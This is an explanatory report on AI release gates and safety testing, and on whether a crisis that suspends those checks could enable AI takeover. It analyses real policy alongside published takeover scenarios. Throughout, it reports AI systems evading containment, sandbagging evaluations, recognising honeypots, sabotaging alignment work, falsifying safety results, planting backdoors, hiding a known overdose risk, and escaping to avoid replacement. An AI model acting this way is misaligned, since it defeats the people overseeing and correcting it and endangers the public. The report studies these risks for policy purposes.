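# Suspended safety testing and release gates in AI takeover scenarios

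## Release gates, safety evaluation and the argument from emergency

A release gate is a rule that an AI model may not move to a wider use until it meets a stated condition, such as passing a safety test. Companies and legislators write such rules mainly for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. In an AI takeover, AI systems end up with power that people cannot take back. In some published takeover stories, this happens because people in a crisis skip or overrule the checks that would have stopped a dangerous system. The crisis may be a war scare, a pandemic or a rival's lead.

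The dangerous system in these stories is misaligned, meaning that it pursues goals its developers did not intend. The outcome to avoid is loss of control, in which people can no longer correct, stop or contain an AI system. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the science by more than 100 experts, adds that there must be no clear path to regaining control. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), a study for the research institute RAND, requires only that human oversight fail to constrain an autonomous system adequately, with unintended and potentially catastrophic results. An incident could therefore meet RAND's definition even if engineers later regained control.

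### Evaluations, reviews and gates

A safety evaluation tests a model for dangerous abilities or behaviour. An ability test might measure whether a model can break into a well-defended network. A behaviour test might give the model a long task and check whether it gets around a restriction its user set. The difference matters because a model can be very capable without being misaligned, and a takeover story needs a test that would have revealed the misalignment.

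External review is safety evaluation or judgement by someone outside the developer. According to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026), outside evaluators have mostly tested models through an external interface before deployment, so they have seen little of how a company uses and monitors its models internally. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) notes that they also tend to get days rather than weeks for their evaluations. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes a more demanding form of review, in which outsiders with deep access to non-public information evaluate a company's systems and practices and verify its safety claims.

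Companies have begun to try something closer to this. Charnock and colleagues report that in March 2026 a staff member of METR, a non-profit evaluator, spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents, and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. In November 2026 OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce as assessors who would work inside the company.

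A release gate attaches a consequence to the result of a test or review, which can't stop a model by itself. In 2023 the UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* described the basic approach, in which a developer sets risk thresholds in advance, commits to specific protections at each one, and is prepared to pause development or deployment if those protections are missing. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, which follows this approach, the company commits not to deploy a model that reaches a "High" level of dangerous ability until it has sufficiently reduced the associated risks.

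OpenAI wrote that gate for itself. An internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leadership can approve or reject them, and a committee of the board oversees the decision. A binding gate, by contrast, can be enforced by someone other than the developer. Bengio and colleagues found in February 2026 that most risk management for frontier AI was still voluntary, although a few jurisdictions had started to turn some practices into law.

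### Where a gate can stand

A gate can apply at several points in a model's life, the earliest being the decision to start or continue training. OpenAI's model Astra reached that gate in 2026. In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* disclosed preliminary evidence that Astra might reach "Critical", the top level of hacking ability in the company's framework. Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that it had reached that level. With the right tools and access, the model could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. A High rating holds up deployment, but a Critical rating also requires safeguards during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to deploy the model.

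OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, goes beyond the company's framework. It argues that nobody should continue a frontier run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) without structured safety documentation. Ideally this would be a safety case, a structured argument from evidence that a system is acceptably safe in a given setting. OpenAI calls that standard an aspiration and concedes that it is hard to make such arguments as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power.

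The next stage is internal deployment, in which a company uses its own model before or without releasing it publicly. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, makes this a separate stage between research and external deployment. According to a Japanese news report on the document, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a research model works in isolation, while a model in internal deployment can reach the internet, the staff's Slack messages, OpenAI's source code and its internal infrastructure. Before a model is deployed internally, a safety review has to assess both the model and its safeguards, and the company tests the model's alignment and how easily staff can monitor its behaviour.

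OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how limited internal use of a model trained for long-running tasks exposed new kinds of failure that the company's pre-deployment evaluations had missed. OpenAI paused access, wrote new evaluations and built a monitor that follows a whole working session instead of single actions. It reports that the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misaligned actions when it replayed situations in which the model had misbehaved. This small, reversible step past the release gate provided evidence that the earlier evaluations had not, which supports staged access but also shows why passing a test shouldn't be treated as proof of safety.

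In a takeover scenario, the internal release gate probably matters most. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) points out that companies often run internal versions of their models with fewer safeguards, and can let them modify code, start training runs and direct other AI systems. An outside customer's chatbot has no such permissions. Two proposals from November 2026 would restrict internal use. *If it's not safe for the public* (Brinton, 2026) would allow companies to use only publicly released models for their internal research and development. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) would impose a fixed waiting period on each covered version of a model, starting at 10 days and possibly rising to 90. The period would begin when the developer files a digital fingerprint of that version with an auditor, and until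 it ended the developer could use the version internally only for safety testing.

annawang's proposal includes an exception for emergencies, which makes it a convenient illustration of a waiver: a decision by a named authority that a gate need not be met in a particular case. If a harmful model were already causing damage and the developer had just trained a patched one that could counter it, the auditor could clear that single version early, for that incident only. The body that sets the rules would then confirm or revoke the decision.

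A company may grant limited access to a model between internal use and public release. 日本時事新聞 reports that OpenAI offers stronger capabilities to vetted security specialists through a programme called Daybreak, and to vetted life scientists through one called Rosalind. Access at this gate depends as much on the user as on the model. Public release then involves a wider round of alignment and safety evaluations, a published summary of the results and, for OpenAI's most capable models, third-party testing.

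Passing a test for public use does not establish that a model is safe for use by a government or its armed forces, because officials may connect it to networks, intelligence or weapons that the public cannot access. Toh (2026), in *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI*, argues that safeguards must cover risky non-public uses of advanced models as well as public releases. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, offers the fullest design for gates on the government side. The design is for a hypothetical single project, run by the US government, to build AI that matches people at every cognitive task. Congress would give a board of technical experts legal power to approve or refuse the training of new models and any expansion of a system's permissions. At formal checkpoints, the project would have to show that continuing was safe, rather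 than continue until someone showed that it was dangerous.

### Four ways past a gate

Stories of takeover often run together four quite different events, and the remedies for them have little in common.

Officials *suspend* a gate when they openly and temporarily set it aside because of a crisis. For example, during a cyberattack on the power grid, a president might allow the armed forces to use untested frontier models for ninety days. The natural protection is to limit who may declare such an emergency suspension and how long it may last.

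Decision-makers *outvote* a gate when the check takes place, the reviewers object, and the decision-makers use their authority to go ahead anyway. In one ending of *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025, a committee votes to keep using a system that the company's own safety researchers have reported as misaligned. Better tests would not have helped, because the committee already had the warning. The outcome in such cases depends on who makes the final decision, which under OpenAI's framework is the company's leadership.

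A model *evades* a gate when it gets past the check without anyone's permission. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* acknowledges that in July 2026 OpenAI models undergoing a cybersecurity evaluation circumvented the controls meant to isolate them and compromised systems at Hugging Face, another AI company. This was a failure of containment rather than of a release test, but the models reached the outside world before anyone had decided to let them. A less visible form of evasion is sandbagging, in which a model performs below its real ability on an evaluation.

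In some cases there is no gate to suspend. Kwon and Casper found that the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a federal bill introduced in the US in September 2025, would be enforced only once a company released a system externally. A company that used a system only internally would face no enforcement, however dangerous the system was, and so would not need to claim an emergency to avoid the rule.

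A gate can also weaken through gradual erosion, a series of small exceptions, such as a shorter test or a narrower definition, none of them declared as an emergency. This differs from the ratchet, the claim that powers gained or checks lost in a crisis are only partly reversed afterwards, because erosion does not require a crisis.

### The argument in five premises

The argument from emergency concerns one of these events, the suspended gate. Its conclusion is that a crisis lets a misaligned system acquire access and authority that it would not have gained if it had been tested. This conclusion holds only if five premises are true.

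1. A gate exists.
2. In a crisis someone has the power to waive it.
3. That person waives it instead of tightening it.
4. The skipped test would have exposed the misaligned system.
5. The waiver lasts long enough for the system to gain access and authority.

Take away any one and the suspension no longer explains the takeover. If no gate stood between the system and the power it gained, there was nothing to suspend. If nobody can waive the gate, the crisis produces pressure and no exemption. (Power in practice is enough for premise 2; a leader whom nobody will stop does not need a clause in a statute.)

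Premise 3 is easy to overlook because readers of a story already know how the frightened official will react. A crisis can also make people more careful. This is especially plausible in an AI-caused emergency, meaning a crisis produced by an AI system's actions or by people misusing one, because the crisis is then evidence that the existing checks were too weak. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI tightened its requirements for training, testing and release.

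Premise 4 is the counterfactual claim that the full test would have stopped the system. If the official had insisted on the test and the system had passed, it would have gained the same access a few weeks later, with a certificate, and the waiver would have changed only the timing. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish test settings from real use, so a test may not detect a dangerous system. An outvoted gate is different because the test has already produced a warning, and the argument needs a premise about why people ignored it.

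Premise 5 concerns time, and whether it holds depends on defences other than the gate. In September 2026 an OpenAI research agent found a fault in its isolated environment and sent questions to an outside chatbot. A monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes, a person began investigating three minutes later, and OpenAI stopped the job after two and a half hours, according to 日本時事新聞. Skipping a test does little lasting harm if monitoring catches a misaligned system that quickly after a waiver, but the outlook is much worse if the waiver runs for months while officials hand the system more and more of the crisis response. Somani and colleagues found no clear thresholds for when a loss-of-control incident should trigger an emergency response, so it is unclear how quickly anyone would respond.

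Because the argument needs all five, its probability is a product. Give each premise a 70 per cent chance, with each figure assuming that the premises before it hold. Then

0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 ≈ 0.17,

or about one in six. The 70s are invented, chosen only to show how five claims that each sound likely can combine into one that does not. At 90 per cent apiece the result is 59 per cent. One weak premise also does a great deal of damage: leave four at 70 per cent, put the chance that the test would have worked at 20 per cent, and the product falls to about 5 per cent.

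Multiplying five separate guesses can also mislead in the other direction, usually by giving too low a number, because the premises are not independent. A government frightened enough to waive a gate is likely to be frightened enough to renew the waiver, so once premise 3 has come true, the probability of premise 5 may be well above what an observer would have guessed beforehand. The figure of 17 per cent also covers only one crisis and assumes that the system behind the gate is misaligned. Over three such crises, if they were independent, the chance that all five premises would hold in at least one is about 42 per cent. A ratchet would raise that chance, since the first waiver would make the second easier.

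AI takeover could be likely even if the argument from emergency is unlikely to cause it, because takeover could happen without anyone waiving a safety test. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) describes a company that unknowingly automates its AI research with a scheming system, one that covertly pursues misaligned goals. The system gathers resources undetected, without a public release or a waiver. Hastings-Woodhouse adds that a sufficiently powerful model could copy itself off the company's hardware before its training was complete. Bengio and colleagues describe passive loss of control, in which people come to rely on AI for so many important decisions that they gradually lose control, without anyone breaking or suspending any rules. A misaligned system may also pass every test.

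## What published takeover scenarios say about testing and emergencies

In the best-known AI takeover scenarios, nobody formally suspends a safety test to deal with an emergency. Instead, the checks fail because they cover the wrong models, decision-makers overrule them, or the AI gets around them. In one scenario, a president relaxes a ban on releasing powerful models, openly and for a fixed term, because of competition with China rather than a crisis. The scenario ends before it is clear whether the decision was a disaster.

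### The committee that had the warning

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) follows OpenBrain, a fictional American company that competes with China's DeepCent and uses each generation of its AI to build the next. Early in 2027, OpenBrain withholds a model called Agent-2 from release, citing its dangers, but keeps using it for its own research, as it had wanted to do anyway.

That choice also shuts out Britain's AI Security Institute. OpenBrain had agreed to share models with the institute before deployment, but had defined deployment as external only. By May the company is running the much stronger Agent-3 internally and has no near-term plan to release even Agent-2, so the institute sees neither model, even though nobody has waived any requirement. Kwon and Casper found the same gap in a real American bill.

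In July OpenBrain releases Agent-3-mini, a cheaper model that it gave to outside evaluators a week earlier. One evaluator trains it further on public data about biological weapons, and it then gives amateurs frighteningly good instructions for designing one. The government fears that terrorists might be able to destroy civilisation if they obtained the model's weights, the numbers needed to run a copy. OpenBrain responds that the model resists attempts to trick it, so terrorists can't get much out of it while it runs on the company's own servers. It isn't clear that a longer test would have helped, since the evaluators found the danger within the week. Competitors ask for immediate regulation to slow OpenBrain down, but the company already has the President's support.

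Agent-4, the model that matters for the takeover, arrives in September. OpenBrain tests it with honeypots, staged situations in which a model could misbehave apparently unobserved. These are shorter and simpler than Agent-4's real work, so it recognises them and behaves well. Two other sources give better evidence. Adding random noise to copies of Agent-4 improves their performance on some alignment tasks, which suggests that the model had been quietly sabotaging that work. Probes of its internal activity also detect frequent thoughts about deception and takeover, though such probes sometimes give false alarms.

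The safety team wants to shelve Agent-4. In October a whistleblower leaks the team's memo to the *New York Times*, Congress issues subpoenas, and foreign leaders demand a pause. The White House responds by tightening control through a new Oversight Committee of company managers and government officials. The researchers tell the committee that Agent-4 may be misaligned and that continuing to trust it risks a takeover. Their opponents reply that the evidence is inconclusive and DeepCent is only two months behind. The committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4, with some extra safety training that removes the warning signs but leaves the misalignment in place.

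The crisis in *AI 2027* creates a check, but the people running it vote the wrong way. The government's contingency plans also run counter to the argument that an emergency justifies suspending safety testing, because they are plans to stop the AI. In August, officials and the company had agreed to build an emergency shutdown system for data centres where anything suspicious turned up. Nobody uses it in the ending that leads to takeover.

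Later checks do no better. Agent-4 designs its successor, Agent-5, to serve Agent-4's interests, and OpenBrain starts using Agent-5 internally after some debate. OpenBrain releases it publicly in 2028 after a safety case demonstrates that it would always refuse malicious requests. That may well be true, but the safety case does not address the danger from Agent-5's own goals.

AI 2027 does include one open waiver of rules, prompted by a war scare. By 2028, Agent-5 has convinced American commanders that China is building terrifying new weapons, and the Chinese AI is making the same case about the United States in Beijing. Both countries create special economic zones where AI plans production and officials waive red tape, and by the end of the year the zones are producing a million robots a month. The waived rules govern factories and laboratories. Dropping them gives Agent-5 an industrial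 base, but by then it already dominates the government and has most of what it needs. AI Futures Project, the non-profit behind the scenario, puts the last month in which people plausibly had a chance of keeping control at December 2027, before the zones exist.

### A war and a plague that suspend nothing

Clymer's *How AI Takeover Might Happen in Two Years* (2025) starts with stronger government controls, which nobody in the story suspends. In February 2026, an executive order forbids companies from creating "human-competitive AI" without appropriate safeguards. National Security Agency specialists have to attack each company's security, and government employees have to sit in on training runs. The leading company, OpenEye, can make its public assistant more capable only as far as the government allows.

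The order fails because OpenEye's best model, U3, is already misaligned and has been hiding it. In March U3 plants malware throughout the company's software and takes command of its data centres. From then on it controls the results of every safety experiment, making promising methods of reading an AI's thoughts look worthless and flawed ones look like breakthroughs. When a competing AI accuses U3 of being misaligned, officials dismiss the accusation, reasoning that trailing companies have every incentive to call the leader reckless.

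Clymer then adds two emergencies of the kind the argument from emergency is about. U3 forges intelligence that convinces the United States and China that each is about to attack, and starts a war between them with a fake order to an American warship. Within weeks, engineered pathogens appear in 30 major cities. Neither event leads anyone to relax a rule about AI, and U3 doesn't need them to, because it had spread to foreign data centres and its own hidden computers months before. The war uses up both countries' missiles and wears down their navies, and the pathogens then kill most of the people who might have organised a defence.

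Two details come closer to a waiver. The president removes permit requirements so that companies can build data centres faster, much as the governments in *AI 2027* remove obstacles to building factories. And when the United States and China agree not to deploy dramatically superhuman AI, they exempt military uses and some small research projects from the start. Such an exemption can let the armed forces adopt a dangerous system without any later emergency decision.

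### Crises that tighten the checks

*What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), a sequel to *AI 2027* by the AI Futures Project, has the clearest case of a disaster leading to more testing. The main changes from the original story are that OpenBrain has two American competitors only a month behind it and that Agent-4 fights back when people try to shut it down.

One competitor, NeuroMorph, releases a model that a hospital network uses to update its medicine-dispensing software. The model removes a rarely triggered safety check to make the software faster, and four intensive-care patients die. According to its logs, the model had identified the risk of overdose but had not reported it. NeuroMorph withdraws the model. Congress passes a long-debated bill that requires companies to give the Department of Energy the weights of frontier models for national-security testing.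 It also approves $1.5 billion for research on understanding and controlling AI.

When the memo about Agent-4 leaks in this version, the President orders Agent-4 and a competing model, Elara-3, to test each other. The results are ambiguous, but the White House decides it can't keep running a system that is probably misaligned, and orders OpenBrain to shut Agent-4 down. The order comes too late because Agent-4 has already let Chinese hackers steal a copy of it.

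Soon afterwards the United States discovers that it has fallen behind China. The President decides there is no more time to deliberate and uses the Defense Production Act, a law that lets presidents direct private industry for national defence, to move most of OpenBrain's computing power to the company that makes Elara-3. This is the closest the AI Futures Project's sequel comes to the argument from emergency, because the President, pressed for time, chooses which AI the country will rely on while the tests are still running. But the tests continue, and the company devotes a fifth of its computing power to alignment and control. Elara-3 turns out to be aligned. If it had not been, the same order would have put the country's computing power behind a misaligned system before anyone had finished checking it.

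Other governments in the sequel act more like the frightened officials in the argument. Agent-4 leaks its own weights and offers its services around the world, and more than a dozen countries accept because they fear American domination. As war approaches, many of them let it control targeting for drones and missiles. These governments do give Agent-4 authority out of fear, but they have no test to suspend because they refuse the American inspections that might have hindered it.

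*Advanced AI* (Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, 2025) describes five futures with two endings each, and in these too, crises mostly lead to tighter rules. In "Plateau", a wave of AI-assisted hacking leads the United States, the European Union and China to ban open publication of the largest models. In "Take-off", terrorists use an AI without safeguards to plan an attack with an engineered virus, and the authorities only just contain it. Governments then crack down on biology laboratories and monitor wastewater, but the AI race continues as before.

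In the "Diplomacy" scenario, the government's testing centre worries that a new model, Nova, could speed up the design of pathogens, and asks its developer, FrontierAI, to delay the release. The chief executive agrees, although he complains to the President, and Nova gets conditional approval in September, about eight months after the company submitted it. The centre was competent enough to find a serious danger and the release was delayed, but neither prevents Nova from escaping. Months before the release, while helping engineers with security, Nova had planted backdoors in the company's internal systems. After the release, one copy uses a backdoor to escape and makes about $140,000 from fraud. The President calls on American companies to pause further deployments.

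### The nearest thing to a waiver

"Diplomacy" also contains the decision that comes closest to a formal suspension. By 2029 the United States and China have agreed to stop their companies from publicly releasing more capable models, but let them continue internal development. In one ending, FrontierAI's chief executive asks a new president in July 2031 to reconsider, arguing that wide deployment would bring enormous growth and keep the United States scientifically ahead of China.

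After weeks of consultation, the President announces a twelve-month "controlled pilot". FrontierAI may run a limited number of AI research agents on government-approved scientific projects. The agents must stay inside classified Department of Energy computing clusters with no outside connection, and the testing centre receives continuous data on what they do. China announces a similar pilot within days. Generals on both sides privately treat the year as a sprint for scientific advantage.

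This has most of the features of a waiver: a named authority, a public decision, a limited scope and an end date. No emergency prompts it, though, and its conditions are tighter than those many companies put on their own internal models. The state of the science is worrying, because alignment research has lagged and the newest models no longer reason in text that people can read. In the scenario's other ending, the two governments also relax their ban, but only after researchers have made models much harder to trick. That difference matters because a fixed term and a secure building don't show whether a model is safe, which is what a test was supposed to do.

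In the story of Sable, an AI in Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), people turn to stronger AI during an emergency that an AI caused.

### Stories with nobody at the gate

In several scenarios, officials never have a chance to insist on a test. In *It Looks Like You're Trying To Take Over The World*, a 2022 short story by Gwern Branwen, a researcher reruns an experiment because a reviewer wanted error bars, and the resulting model escapes through flaws in ordinary software. A release gate would not have stopped it, because nobody was planning to release it. According to *Clippy²*, a reader's summary of the story, governments had adopted rules after an earlier AI incident, but research continued under competitive pressure.

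*AI 2027 - Rogue Replication Timeline* branches from *AI 2027* in mid-2026, when AI systems start copying themselves across the internet without permission. In a companion piece by the same author, *What if Agent-4 breaks out?*, the turning point comes in October 2027, when Agent-4 escapes because it has found plans to replace it with a safer model.

Two of the scenarios by Özcan and colleagues have almost no release gates. In "Take-off", models receive only minimal checks against immediate misuse, and FrontierAI skips time-consuming safeguards on a model it keeps for internal use. Researchers who raise concerns get poor performance reviews. In "Arms Race", a secret government project sidelines safety well before any fighting. In one ending, war breaks out, commanders leave more and more decisions to AI, and cyberattacks go ahead without review. The war increases the AI's authority, but the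 two governments had already automated much of their command structures in peacetime.

Sorted by the four ways past a gate, the main checks in these stories come out as follows.

| Scenario and check | What happens | Way past the gate | Competitive pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027*: British access before deployment | The agreement covers external deployment only | No gate | None stated |
| *AI 2027*: outside test of Agent-3-mini | Evaluators find danger and the company releases it | Outvoted | New models from American competitors |
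| *AI 2027*: committee review of Agent-4 | Members vote 6–4 to continue | Outvoted | China two months behind |
| *AI 2027*: regulation in economic zones | Governments waive it to build weapons faster | Suspended, but not a release gate | Arms race with China |
| Clymer: executive order on safeguards | It stays in force while U3 controls the test results | Evaded | Competitors four to seven months behind |
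| AI Futures Project's sequel: shutdown of Agent-4 | The President orders it after a copy has escaped | Evaded | Fear of losing to China |
| Özcan and colleagues, "Diplomacy": test of Nova | Nova gains approval after a delay, then escapes | Evaded | None stated |
| Özcan and colleagues, "Diplomacy": ban on public release | The President allows a twelve-month pilot | Suspended, without an emergency | Scientific race with China |
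| Özcan and colleagues, "Take-off": testing before release | Developers run minimal checks | No gate | Fear of losing six months |
| Özcan and colleagues, "Arms Race": military AI | A secret project sidelines safety | No gate | China close behind |
| Branwen's story: rules after an earlier incident | A routine experiment produces the model, which escapes | Evaded | Competition between developers |
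| *What if Agent-4 breaks out?*: replacement of Agent-4 | Agent-4 escapes on learning of the plan | Evaded | None stated |

Five of the twelve cases involve evasion and two involve suspension. Only the economic zones were prompted by a war scare, and they waive rules other than safety testing and release gates.

### How much a close rival explains

In most of these stories, people cite rivalry as their reason for pressing on, but the size of the rival's lag explains much less. Characters refuse to slow down whether the competition is two, four, six or seven months behind. In *AI 2027*, DeepCent slips from two months behind to three, and China offers unprecedented concessions in return for a pause. OpenBrain's leaders then treat their growing lead as another reason to continue, asking the President why they should stop when they are winning.

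The same scenario has a second ending in which OpenBrain, with the same committee, evidence and two-month lead, shuts Agent-4 down. In the sequel, the race is even tighter and the White House still orders a shutdown. One plausible reason is that the sequel's government has a decent substitute, Elara-3. In the original, the safety team could only offer a return to the weaker Agent-3 while it designed something more trustworthy, so stopping was a bigger setback.

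The quality of the evidence matters at least as much as rivalry. The case against Agent-4 is circumstantial when OpenBrain's managers first hear it. The worried researchers in "Take-off" can point only to outputs that seem too perfect, and the lie detectors in Clymer's story detect nothing. But governments with the same rivals impose restrictions after four deaths in a hospital, or after a fraud that anyone can understand. Rivalry seems to outweigh caution when the warning is ambiguous. This fits the warning in the overview of the Centre for Future Generations' *Advanced AI* that market incentives and geopolitical rivalry encourage superficial shortcuts in safety.

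Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the *AI 2027* team now wants the United States and China to agree to a verified slowdown that would delay superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, until 2040. Companies would disclose everything except their models' weights so that outsiders could check their work. The slowdown would weaken the excuse that a competitor is catching up, and disclosure would make it harder to call the evidence inconclusive.

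### A plot device is not evidence

These scenarios reflect what their authors chose to write. A takeover story needs its checks to fail, so neither those failures nor the number of plots listed in a table is evidence of how often real checks would fail.

*AI 2027* can be defended as more than an invented plot because it draws on about 25 tabletop exercises, in which players act out the decisions of companies and governments, and on comments from more than 100 people, including dozens of experts. Its authors wrote one period at a time, asking what would happen next, then threw the result away and started again. They say their goal is predictive accuracy, and that the ending with the 6–4 vote to continue seemed most plausible to them. They wrote the slowdown ending afterwards to depict a more hopeful outcome.

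The process behind *AI 2027* supports some parts of the story better than others. Just before the committee vote, *AI 2027* warns that its account of the strategies of systems more capable than the best humans is now guesswork, and compares the task to predicting the moves of a much better chess player. The vote itself is a human decision, which tabletop exercises are reasonably good at exploring, but a count of how often players in the exercises chose to keep using a suspect model would be much stronger evidence than a single scripted vote. *Introducing AI 2027*, Scott Alexander's announcement of the project, answers "Sort of no" to the question of whether the team really expects things to move so fast.

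Other authors claim less for their scenarios. Clymer calls his a worst nightmare, not a prediction, and expects his guesses about the final stages to be wildly off. Branwen wanted to stretch readers' imaginations. Özcan and colleagues explore how different assumptions lead to different policy problems. One of the listed assumptions of "Take-off" is that the race for supremacy overrides safety, so rivalry defeats testing in that scenario because the authors assumed it would. Similarly, the sequel's tougher testing laws reflect its author's starting assumption that the American government would react more competently than in the original.

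These scenarios are also not independent forecasts. Clymer thanks two of the *AI 2027* authors for conversations that inspired his story. The sequel and the rogue replication timeline both start from *AI 2027*, and the Centre for Future Generations sought informal feedback from existing scenario projects, including *AI 2027*. If these people all overlook something about emergency powers, several of the scenarios will too.

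Several of these scenarios reach a takeover without a waiver, but that doesn't show that waivers are unlikely. Most of these scenarios are set in a world where developers test their models voluntarily or on terms they helped set, so a company can ignore a warning without asking a president for an exemption. The controlled pilot comes from one of the few scenarios in which governments had already imposed a binding restriction on release.

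## Whether binding release gates on frontier AI exist

Binding restrictions on release are rare. As of December 2026, neither the United States nor the European Union has a general law requiring a developer to get permission before releasing a frontier model. China checks chatbots before they open to the public, but mostly for the content of their answers. Elsewhere the gates are mainly company promises and requests from officials. Premise 1 of the argument from emergency, that a gate exists, is true only in a weak sense, because the people behind most of these gates could set them aside even without an emergency.

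### The American order of June 2026

President Trump signed *Executive Order 14409* (2026) on 2 June. It told agencies to design a voluntary framework for examining powerful models before release. The director of the National Security Agency uses classified tests to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". A developer can then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners", and can work with officials to choose those partners. *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR, notes that a rejected draft from May allowed up to 90 days and that some in the industry had pushed for 14.

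The order does not require developers to take part, wait 30 days or fix what officials find. It also states that its section on frontier models does not authorise mandatory licensing or preclearance. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) says the review could miss a dangerous model if major developers decline to join, the criteria are too narrow or the review is too short.

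Even with full participation, the review might not catch the kind of system that takes over in the scenarios. The classified tests measure hacking ability, so a misaligned model with unremarkable hacking skills might never be covered. Officials could also test a covered model for a month without examining how it behaves when it detects no monitoring.

The order also promises that the best and most secure technology will be "deployed rapidly to confront any and all threats", and it tells officials to help government agencies, rural hospitals and local utilities get access to tools including, where appropriate, covered models. Three days later, according to the Congressional Research Service, a presidential memorandum directed national security agencies to work with industry to make the most advanced models broadly available to their staff, while ensuring that the systems they adopt are controllable.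 An official who wanted to rush a new model into service during a cyberattack could cite the June order and would not have to suspend it.

A White House official confirmed on 3 August that the framework was final (CBS News, *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*). The administration went through it with leading companies the next day but had still not published it in mid-October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed basic points that remained unclear, including which models the framework covers.

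The known details come from people briefed on the meetings. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the framework covers closed models with "state-of-the-art" capabilities and national security risks, but doesn't clearly define either term. It excludes open models, whose weights anyone can download. During the 30-day review, the developer would have to keep the model in a high-security environment, log who used it and limit its own employees' access.

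That last provision would gate internal deployment, which *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026) describes as a blind spot in many earlier proposals. But officials encouraged companies to submit models as close to public release as possible, so a company could use a model for months to write code and run experiments before the limits began. In *AI 2027*, Agent-4 does its damage during that period.

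### Licensing in practice

Two events in June 2026 led several commentators to conclude that the voluntary system was not voluntary in practice. The first began on 9 June, when Anthropic released two versions of a new model: Fable 5, for general use, and Mythos 5, with fewer safeguards, for a small group of security partners. On 12 June the Commerce Department, after learning of a way around Fable 5's safeguards, ordered the company to cut off every foreign national, including its own employees. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut both models down for everyone. The controls ended on 30 June, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). By then the company had trained a new filter to block the reported technique, and Commerce lifted the requirement after Anthropic agreed to security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls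 on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*.

Commerce has not published the order or its legal basis. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, thinks it most likely relied on export control law, which lets the department impose a licence requirement on a company immediately by letter, without public consultation. The law clearly covers the export of a model's weights, but it is much less clear that a foreigner who types a question into a model on an American server has received an export. The House of Representatives had passed a bill in January to extend the law to such remote access. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) adds that Commerce had regularly used such letters for chip sales to particular customers, but never so broadly. Although its legality is doubtful, the order kept Fable 5 from the public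 for more than two weeks.

The second event concerned GPT-5.6, which OpenAI had not yet released. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported on 25 June that two White House offices had asked the company to offer the model only to a small group of government-approved partners at first. It was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch. *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* (Stan, 2026) reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told staff the government would be "approving access customer by customer". Quartz (2026) put the number of partners at 20.

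OpenAI described the preview as part of its continuing work with the government and said this kind of process should not become the long-term default. It planned to make the model generally available in the coming weeks.

Lee (2026) stated his conclusion in his title, *The US now has a de facto model licensing system*. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours light regulation, complained in almost the same words, according to Nolan. The White House had denied overseeing models at all and called such government overreach a threat to free speech and innovation, according to the law firm King & Spalding.

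Lee's claim is right about the White House's power over AI companies. A company that had just watched a competitor lose its two best models could hardly treat a White House request as optional. TechTarget similarly says that a voluntary review may not be voluntary in practice for vendors that want federal contracts.

But besides the power to refuse a release, a licensing system has a standard that applicants can read, covers competitors equally, and keeps unlicensed models off the market even if no official has noticed them. The American arrangement lacks all three features. The threshold is classified, and Rozenshtein reports that the government had no plans to put similar controls on other models with comparable hacking ability. When Anthropic tried to reproduce the one working exploit in the report that alarmed officials, every other model it tested could write it too, including several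 much weaker ones. Anthropic responded by asking for regulations that apply to every frontier developer.

This matters a great deal for the argument from emergency. Under a licensing law, a president who wanted an untested model quickly would need a signed exemption. Under the 2026 arrangement, officials can let the model through by not asking for a delay. They can delay releases in normal times and stop doing so in an emergency without leaving any document that a court or newspaper could examine.

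### State and foreign law

California's SB 53 has been in force since 1 January 2026. It applies mainly to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Each company must publish a framework explaining how it assesses and limits catastrophic risks, including the risk that a model evades its developer's control. It must also publish a report on each new frontier model by the time it deploys the model. The framework must also cover the company's internal use of its models, and the company must regularly send the state a summary of the risks from that use.

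*Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing the law, explains that the law leaves companies to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence because they hold most of the technical expertise. Public bodies check the companies' claims, but no state official approves a release. The law is meant to produce better evidence for later policy.

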